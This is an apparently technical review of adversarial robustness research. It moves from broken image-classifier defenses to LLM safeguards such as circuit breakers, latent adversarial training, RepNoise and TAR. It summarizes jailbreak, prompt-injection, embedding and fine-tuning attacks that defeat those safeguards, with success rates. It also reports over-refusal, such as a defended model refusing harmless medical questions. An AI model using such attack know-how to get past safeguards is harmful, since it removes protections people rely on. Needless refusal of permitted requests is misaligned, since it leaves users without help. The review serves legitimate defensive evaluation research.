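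Ensemble diversity trains several models to disagree about the wrong classes. The original evaluation used a ten-step attack in which each step could change a pixel by a tenth of the allowed limit, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Restarts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

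Asymmetrical adversarial training was the defense that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to withstand attack. It has one detector per class and picks the class with the highest score. The inventors tested it with an attack that maximized the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising all ten scores equally also does this without changing the answer. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time, and compared its score with the highest of the others, lowered accuracy to 37%.

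Other evaluations attacked the wrong part of the system. One defense compresses a picture before classifying it, but its inventors had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the classifier without the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. Another defense, a generative classifier, added up four scores for each class, but only one of them had much effect on the answer. Attacking that score alone reduced accuracy below 5%.

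### Why the attack has to be made by hand

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, based on an informal "no-free-lunch" argument that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. k-Winners-Take-All stops plain gradient descent, and the noise detector stops anything that maximizes confidence. An attack that was adaptive against an earlier defense becomes a fixed attack when an evaluator reuses it on a new one, and many of the inventors had reused attacks this way.

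Breaking a defense can be quick. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) recorded his screen while breaking a detector, and took two and a half hours from opening the code to the final attack. The defense plants a weakness in the classifier so that attacks drift toward it and become recognizable. Its inventors reported a detection score (AUC) of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Carlini's first attempt lowered the score to 0.46 using a type of loss function that the inventors had also tried, and he could not explain why it had failed for them. An improved version lowered it to 0.02. The inventors then amended the defense, and Carlini did not test the new version.

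### AutoAttack, Square Attack and RobustBench

Most inventors will not attack their own work as skillfully as an experienced outsider, so a good standard test is still useful. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these uses a new loss:

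−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 12, 8 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(12 − 8)/(12 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so inflating the logits, as defensive distillation did, doesn't stop this attack. The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth uses no gradients.

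Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues also examined four of the same defenses, and their handmade attacks completely broke two that AutoAttack broke only partly.

The fourth attack is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). Its per-pixel version repeatedly picks a random square in the picture, moves each color in it up or down to the limit, and keeps the change if the model's scores get closer to a mistake. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The attack uses only the scores, so a useless gradient doesn't affect it.

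Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained against attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3, under which it keeps about 88% accuracy. They instead limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. At a distance of 2.5, the white-box PGD attack reduced accuracy to 69.2% after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. By the reasoning of the 2018 study, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one by this much is a sign of gradient masking, in this case in an adversarially trained model.

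The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank published models. It excludes some kinds of defense that standard attacks evaluate poorly, such as classifiers with zero gradients. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, to keep inventors from tailoring their defenses to AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack result and the best known robustness estimate for each model. According to RobustBench's project page, there are more than 3,000 papers on robustness, but it is still unclear which approaches work.

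### Adversarial training

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* lists three approaches that have survived: adversarial training, mathematical certification of a network, and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ to minimize the worst-case loss:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ within the budget ]

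The inner maximum defines robustness, so the method trains directly for robustness. The developer approximates the maximum with an attack, as an evaluator does. Gomes (2022) used seven steps of PGD in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

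Training against a one-step attack can cause extreme masking. Gomes trained one classifier this way with a budget of 16/255. It correctly labeled 71.0% of unaltered pictures and 88.5% of pictures altered by that attack, but PGD and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. A model trained against PGD with a budget of 8/255 seemed much sounder, with 29.5% accuracy under a longer PGD attack and 27.5% under AutoAttack. Masking can also be partial. Adversarial Interpolation, a published method, kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack, so it had some real robustness but much less than the PGD result suggested.

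Even when the attack used in training is strong, the protection is narrow. The MNIST classifier that Square Attack broke resisted changes of 0.3 in all 784 pixels of an image, a straight-line distance of 8.4. It failed at a distance of 2.5 because the attacker could concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee. To classify a picture, the defender adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Attackers broke the random defenses of 2018 by averaging over the randomness, but smoothing already uses the average as its classifier. A theorem limits how fast that average can change as the picture changes.

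Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model assigns the most common class to a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with a straight-line distance below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The worst case is a flat decision boundary. Moving the picture a distance r toward it lowers the winning share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half exactly when r = R. If σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

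The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample, so large guarantees require many noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, and R is then 0.62. Doubling R with the same noise would take more than 16 million copies, all with the same label. More noise would also increase R, but it makes the pictures harder to recognize. The defender has to repeat this sampling for every classification, whereas adversarial training requires its extra computation only once.

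The guarantee is also narrow. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8 brightness levels out of 256 moves the picture a straight-line distance of about 1.74. A radius of 0.62 therefore covers a change of fewer than 3 levels in every number. The other kind of certification computes a provable limit from the network's weights. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that neither kind could yet compete with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large.

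### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives averages for each of the leaderboard's four categories. The last column shows how much less accurate the models are, on average, on unaltered pictures than an ordinary model of the same architecture or, in about half the cases, a similar one.

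| Data and budget | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the per-pixel category has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 75.28%. In the 2018 study, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under nearly the same per-pixel limit. Defenses have made real progress since then, but an attacker can still make the leading model mislabel about a quarter of these small pictures. The newest CIFAR-10 models on the list date from 2024.

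The leading model adds a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) to an adversarially trained network. The method suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. This might also flatten some gradients, so the AutoAttack figure is best read as an upper limit on the model's robustness.

New defenses still appear and fail in familiar ways. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. Attacks on it produced changes people could recognize as features of the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this as a side effect of robustness. When evaluators ran AutoAttack on the defense themselves, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

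*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reduced these figures to 11% and 14% with existing techniques. On CIFAR-10, running PGD for 500 steps brought accuracy to 54%. The evaluators then replaced the defense's unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average in a copy of the model. Images crafted to attack this copy lowered the real model's accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the defense's randomness and tuning the attack further brought accuracy to 11%.

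The November 2024 version of the evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack code had an error. It ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and restarted the budget from each round's result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a change could therefore reach 160 brightness levels instead of 8. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from their corrected version. Fort measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test of a stronger model, which is still far below the original claim. He also argues that some successful attacks should not count, because a lecture audience shown an altered picture of a house agreed with the model that it was a road. The evaluators found that only some of their adversarial examples were interpretable in this way.

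Large commercial models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They had no access to these systems' weights, so they made their adversarial examples on public models, using only basic techniques. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or accept forbidden images, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. Refusal training does not help, because the model responds properly to a picture it has misperceived. Zhang and colleagues call visual robustness "largely unsolved".

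## Circuit breakers: rerouting harmful representations

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests but leaves it able to write harmful text, so a jailbreak only has to prevent the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed training that disrupts the activations representing harmful content. They reasoned that the model has to form these activations before it can write the content, whatever prompt an attacker uses, so the defender does not need to anticipate the prompt. This defense is built into the weights and requires no extra computation when the model runs.

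### Two loss terms

The method, representation rerouting, starts with two copies of a refusal-trained model. The developer freezes one as a reference and trains the other with low-rank adapters on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. For models that already refuse well, it leaves out the requests that led to those answers, because a model that reads the request tends to represent a refusal instead. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and some examples of correct refusals.

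Let h₀(x) be the frozen model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads a text x, and h(x) the trained model's activations at the same layer. The two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))), for x in the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖, for x in the retain set

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a layer has only two activations and h₀(x) is (3, 4). The rerouting loss is 1 if h(x) is also (3, 4), 0.96 if it is (4, 3), and 0 if it is (4, −3). It is also 0 for (40, −30), because the cosine ignores length. The retain loss is a straight-line distance, so it penalizes any change.

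At step t of T, training minimizes

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant. All the weight is on rerouting at first, and by the end the two terms count equally. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on a single GPU. Nothing in the losses specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, and in practice it often writes gibberish.

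The rerouting loss is flat once the cosine is negative, but it is used only during training. The released model has no step that, like thermometer encoding, lacks a gradient, so if circuit breakers mask gradients, they do so less directly.

### The first tests

Zou and colleagues tested two open-weight models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model fulfilled with and without circuit breakers.

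| Attack | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Changes to internal activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
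| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. A version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG resisted that attack slightly better, fulfilling 7.8% of requests, but it fulfilled 31.7% on average across attacks and lost much more of its general ability. Zou and colleagues concluded that circuit breakers protect against unforeseen attacks, at least in conversations with one request and one answer.

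How much the defense disrupts ordinary use depends on what users ask. On a sample of real conversations, the Llama model's refusal rate rose only from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a July 2024 report by outside testers, found that it rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. In the discussion under the report, one of the testers added that the model refused to help someone with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Part of the apparent robustness may therefore be oversensitivity to suspicious wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also rejects harmful requests that contain no suspicious words, as another participant pointed out.

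### The embedding attack, repeated

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. An embedding attack optimizes these numbers directly, whether or not they match any real token. This removes the main obstacle to gradient attacks on text and makes the attack the closest equivalent to changing an image's pixels. Zou and colleagues called this threat model unrealistically strong, which is fair for a hosted model that accepts only text, but anyone can run the attack on a downloaded model.

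Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the test in July 2024. They made three simple changes to the attack's optimization, without tuning any of them. The success rate rose from 15.7% on one released model and 9.6% on the other to 100% on both.

This 100% success rate is weaker evidence against circuit breakers than it seems. The attack puts no limit on how far the embeddings may move, and an attack without a limit should always succeed, as the image researchers had noted. Undefended models also reach 100%. The new result shows that the first figures came from a weak attack, but not that circuit breakers are useless against smaller changes or against real text. In the original test, the attack reached only 92.1% and 80.4% even on the undefended models, when 100% was attainable, which was a sign that it needed work.

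### Masked gradients or a weak attack

The attack's weakness doesn't fully explain its low success rate. The same attack worked on 80.4% of requests before Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Llama 3 and on 9.6% afterward, so the training made the attack's search harder. It may have moved harmful behavior further from where the search starts, which would be real resistance, or it may have made the gradient less useful for guiding the search.

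Circuit breakers could plausibly mask gradients by enlarging activations. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often become much larger once the circuit breaker takes effect, which the rerouting loss permits because it ignores length. Both models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. The slope of this rescaling is inversely proportional to the size of the activations, so activations ten times as large give a slope one tenth as steep. The gradient at the input shrinks too, unless the earlier layers amplify changes to the input by the same factor. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would then barely move. Schwinn and Geisler found the original attack very sensitive to its step size, as one would expect if the gradient had shrunk, but a poor choice of step size can make an attack fail on any model.

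Attacks on real text point more toward a badly chosen objective. The usual gradient attack searches for a prompt that maximizes

P(a fixed, agreeable opening | prompt)

on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply. Circuit breakers undermine this assumption. They allow the model to begin a harmful answer and then disrupt the rest, which is why supplying the opening for free worked only 3.3% of the time on Llama 3. An attack can achieve its objective perfectly and still get gibberish. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in a model without circuit breakers: their search made the agreeable opening more than 60% likely, and the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

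They replaced the objective with

average of harm(answer), over the answers the model gives to the prompt

where harm is a score from another language model acting as a judge. They kept the rest of the attack the same, including its use of gradients. Success against circuit breakers on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 50%. If the gradients had carried no information about harmful answers, a new objective could hardly have helped this much. Early attacks on the noise detector among the thirteen defenses of 2020 had failed for the same reason.

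*Breaking Circuit Breakers* offers weaker evidence in the same direction. The testers found the model moderately vulnerable when they changed the response opening that the attack aimed for, and highly vulnerable to prompts chosen for their effect on its internal activations. Critics objected that the first finding came from a single harmful request, which the testers had also used to choose the opening. The testers replied that they had needed to try only four openings. They also said that circuit breakers generalized better than most defenses they had seen.

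Success rates alone can't show how much of the original result came from masking, but other measurements could. One is a plot of the attack loss around the same prompt in the defended and undefended models. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* uses such a plot as a simple first test for masking. More directly, an evaluator could limit how far the embeddings may move and use the strongest available attack to find the smallest change that works on each model. If the distances were about the same, circuit breakers would have hidden the weakness, as in the one-input classifier whose boundary stayed 0.4 away. If the defended model needed much larger changes, some of the resistance would be real. The evaluator could also optimize embeddings on the undefended model and feed them to the defended one. If these worked better than embeddings optimized on the defended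 model, masking would be the likely reason.

On present evidence, the weak test is well established and masking is only a possibility.

### Attacks that need no gradient

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care little why one kind of attack failed if another kind succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They used four kinds of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defenses reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, but 71% of the time against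 one detector, PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the target's answers and a score for each. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. They take this as further evidence that training on a fixed set of known attacks does not generalize. That description fits circuit breakers loosely at best, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and deliberately avoided training on attacks, but the measured success rate doesn't depend on how the defense is described.

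For image classifiers, a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of masking, but it means less for language models. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable in general, because swapping one token for another is too large a change for a gradient to predict its effect reliably. They tested one against only a single defense, a protective prompt called RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning (96% against 98%). In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the gradient attack GCG succeeded on only 44.5% of requests even on the Llama model without circuit breakers, while supplying the opening of the answer succeeded on 84.9%. A failed gradient attack on text is therefore poor evidence of either robustness or masking.

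Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much work it took. For open-weight models, the amount of work matters too. A participant in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued that it would already be a strong result for the defense if a standard attack needed four times as many runs per success.

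Tests with human attackers give some idea of how much effort it takes to break these defenses. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers who could only chat with the models, over as many turns as they liked. Up to three testers could try each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The table shows human and automated success rates on 240 HarmBench requests for two defenses applied to Llama 3 8B. The automated rate counts a request as broken if any of six single-turn attacks succeeded.

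| Defense | Six automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |

These testers had no gradients to follow, so gradient masking could not have affected them. Two of the six automated attacks did use gradients, and they did no better than the other four. The gap comes at least partly from a difference in threat model, since Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Li and colleagues compared defended models only with one another, so their results don't show how much circuit breakers slowed the testers down. The testers did find the model tiresome, because certain words set off gibberish even in answers to ordinary medical questions, and the conversation usually couldn't be recovered afterward.

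Cygnet, Gray Swan's proprietary model, combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Zou and colleagues reported a 0% success rate for nine of their ten tests on it and 7.9% for the embedding attack. The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, a higher rate than against plain circuit breakers.

### Latent adversarial training

The other defense in the table is the closest relative of circuit breakers, because it also works on internal activations. Latent adversarial training is adversarial training with changes to the activations instead of the input, on the theory that activations represent concepts more abstractly. Suppose the first part of the model, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns these into an answer. In the targeted version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness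 to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, proposed, a simulated attacker first looks for the change δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ most likely:

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The developer then adjusts the weights to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ*), y), where y is a harmless answer. The untargeted version, which only pushes the model away from y, protected about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers at once, with a separate limit for each.

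On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time before any further training, 3.9% after additional refusal training, and 0.9% after refusal training combined with adversarial training on embeddings and activations. These rates are not comparable with those of Zou and colleagues, who used a different judge. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method also takes far less compute than adversarial training with GCG, which required over 700 times as many passes through the model.

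Sheshadri and colleagues also added latent adversarial training to unlearning and tested the combination against an attack on the weights. One unlearning method, which trains the model to do badly on hazardous text, lowered an open-weight model's WMDP-Bio score from 62.5% to 37.4%. With latent adversarial training, the score fell to 26.9%, close to guessing. A very short fine-tuning attack raised the scores to 63.0% without latent adversarial training and 55.4% with it. On average across two unlearning methods and both biology and cybersecurity questions, the attack closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it. Latent adversarial training gave a little protection in these tests, but a longer attack might well remove it.

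Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the developer optimizes the attack inside the training loop, and then only against that kind of attack. Latent adversarial training optimizes its attack this way, yet Li and colleagues' testers broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers. One possible explanation is that multi-turn conversations change the activations in ways that the small, bounded changes used in training do not cover. Another is that the simulated attacker was too weak and training caused gradient masking, as it did when image classifiers were trained on one-step attacks. A reasonable check would be to rerun the simulated attack on the finished model with many more steps and from many starting points.

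### Circuit breakers in 2026

Circuit breakers still offer some protection against ordinary attacks, even though they have failed against adaptive ones. In *D-Judge* (2026), they lowered the average success rate of five automated multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B from 45.6% to 17.0%. D-Judge itself, a layer that rewrites the model's answers to mislead attacks that rely on a judge's score, lowered the rate to 10.7% alone and to 3.0% with circuit breakers. But this layer sits outside the weights, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

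*JPU* (2026), which proposes another jailbreak defense, still describes circuit breakers as a generalized defense against diverse attacks. The embedding attack had reached a 100% success rate against them more than a year earlier.

Most of these attacks do not change the weights, and unlike RepNoise and TAR, Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers were not designed to survive fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that rerouting blocks access to a capability without erasing it, and that removing the adapter restores access.

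## RepNoise and TAR: safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Circuit breakers do little against someone who changes the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and fine-tuned it on harmful conversations in five different ways. Jailbreaks succeeded on 1.4% of HarmBench requests before the fine-tuning and on an average of 84.8% afterward. For Llama 3 8B with only ordinary refusal training, the success rate after fine-tuning was 72.5%. Two methods from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, are meant to survive this kind of fine-tuning. Their inventors stated fairly clear threat models and released the protected weights, so other researchers could check the results.

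### Pushing harmful activations toward noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training routes around a model's harmful knowledge and leaves it intact. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove it. They count a defense as successful if an attacker needs more training steps than they can afford. Training minimizes

loss on harmless text + α × noise loss − β × loss on harmful text

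where α and β are constants. The harmless term preserves ordinary abilities. The harmful term has a minus sign, so the model improves its total by predicting harmful answers badly. Without the noise loss, these two terms mostly change the last few layers, and fine-tuning easily reverses the effect.

The noise loss measures how far each layer's activations on harmful text are from normally distributed noise. In theory the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a single activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, its divergence from noise with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation is 3²/2, or 4.5. With a mean of 1, the divergence is 0.5. If every harmful text produced the same distribution of activations, the activations would contain no information about the text for later layers to use.

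In practice the guarantee is weaker. A finished model has no such randomness, so a given text always produces the same activations. Training can only make the activations from many harmful texts, taken together, look like noise, and Rosati and colleagues estimate how far they are from noise using samples. Each text can still produce its own distinct activations, just as an encrypted message looks random but can be decoded. The noise loss can therefore be low while the activations still contain the information.

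RepNoise performed well in its first tests. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B, with and without the defense, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The six attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the RepNoise model's score only to between 0.08 and 0.13. The defense also held when the attack used categories of harm left out of the defense training. Scores on general benchmarks fell by two points at most, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

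Rosati and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how deep the change went. When they kept the earliest layers fixed during the defense training, the protection disappeared. They also trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless questions using the model's activations, and it did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original. This is consistent with RepNoise having removed harmful information, though a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

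Their theoretical argument allows another explanation. It models the chance that training will reach a set of harmful weights, which depends partly on the gradients along the way. A defense based on this argument might make the gradients less helpful without removing much knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues reported that their method could be defeated by higher learning rates and more data, or by a modest change in the data, such as switching to a different collection of harmful questions. Defending against harmful questions did not protect the model against training on toxic text. After harmless training on one of five tasks, a harmful attack raised the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training, and they warned that harmless training might undo the defense.

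### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applies adversarial training to the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can run perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning but doesn't have a significant fraction of the original training budget. They developed the main version to restrict hazardous knowledge and another to preserve refusals.

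It begins by scrambling the hazardous knowledge. For each token in a hazardous text, the developer picks a fixed random vector r and trains the model's activations h to line up with it, by minimizing

1 − |cos(h, r)| + ordinary loss on text the model should still handle

This step alone lowers Llama 3 8B's score on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance. But each token always gets the same random vector, so the vector still identifies the token. Fine-tuning attacks bring the score back to 61.6% on average.

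The developer then trains the scrambled model to resist such attacks. Each round starts by running a simulated attack, 64 steps of fine-tuning, on the current weights θ. The developer measures how the attacked model handles hazardous text, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have produced a less capable model. Over 750 rounds, training minimizes

λ × [average of T(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks] + loss on ordinary text(θ)

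where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, T is a loss that is low when the attack has failed, and λ sets the balance. (The second term also penalizes changes to the activations on ordinary text.) Training a model for how it will respond to later training is called meta-learning. It usually aims for a starting point from which a model learns quickly, and TAR aims for the opposite.

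Computing the gradient of T exactly would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. Write attack(θ) as θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is the total change the attack makes. For a single weight, the chain rule gives

slope of T(attack(θ)) = T′(θ + Δ) × (1 + Δ′(θ))

and the shortcut replaces the last factor with 1. Attackers used the same kind of stand-in slope against thermometer encoding, but here the developer uses it to build the defense. The price is that training ignores how a different starting point would change the attack's path.

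The choice of T mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's loss, but the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few simulated steps while it stayed low in the later ones. They switched to maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the entropy is at most ln(128,256), about 11.76, when all of them are equally likely. With this objective, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

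Their stated aim was to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value. An attacker would see a high, flat loss if every set of harmful weights were far away, but also if some were close by and the gradient didn't point to them, and the objective rewards both cases equally.

The first version of the paper reported tests against 28 attacks and claimed that the safeguard could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

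### The same attacks, run five times

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the developers' original tests on the released weights. For RepNoise, they reproduced the published scores using the original code, which did not shuffle the training examples, so every run was identical. They also ran each attack five times with shuffling turned on, keeping the same code, data and other settings. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

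Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published attacks on TAR, running each with five different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found. But for each attack, the most successful of the five runs raised accuracy from about 25% to above 60%, close to the score of the original Llama 3.

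An attacker keeps only the best run. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five runs works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Reporting one run, or an average of several, therefore understates the risk.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a fault in their tests that helps explain the original results. A standard software component had overridden their choice of random seeds, so the test attacks presented the data in orders that the simulated attacks had used during the defense training. After they fixed this, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times. The loss stayed high in every run for about 500 steps, and the results varied after that.

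Tamirisa and colleagues revised the paper accordingly. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands. Their revised tests use 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other two subjects, normally with 500 steps and three seeds per attack. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Other knowledge" is accuracy on subjects unrelated to the restricted one.

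| Subject | No defense | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best other method, after attacks | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR still does much better than the alternatives on this test. It also costs the model between 7 and 13 points of unrelated knowledge.

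### Implementation, averages and question format

A different implementation of the attack can matter as much as a different seed. Rosati and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues each wrote their own fine-tuning code. When Qi and colleagues used a popular public training library instead, the attacks on RepNoise worked more reliably and left it as vulnerable as the undefended model. Attacks on TAR also became steadier and generally more successful. The original figures therefore partly reflected how well the attack code worked, much as flawed attack code had inflated the results of some image defenses. The two implementations also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

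Averaging results across attacks can also hide a successful one. Of the original 28 attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which both Tamirisa and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found largely defeats the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 29%. The safeguard would appear to work, but an attacker who knew about the two successful attacks would get 60%. Low-rank fine-tuning also takes little compute, so many attackers would probably try it first.

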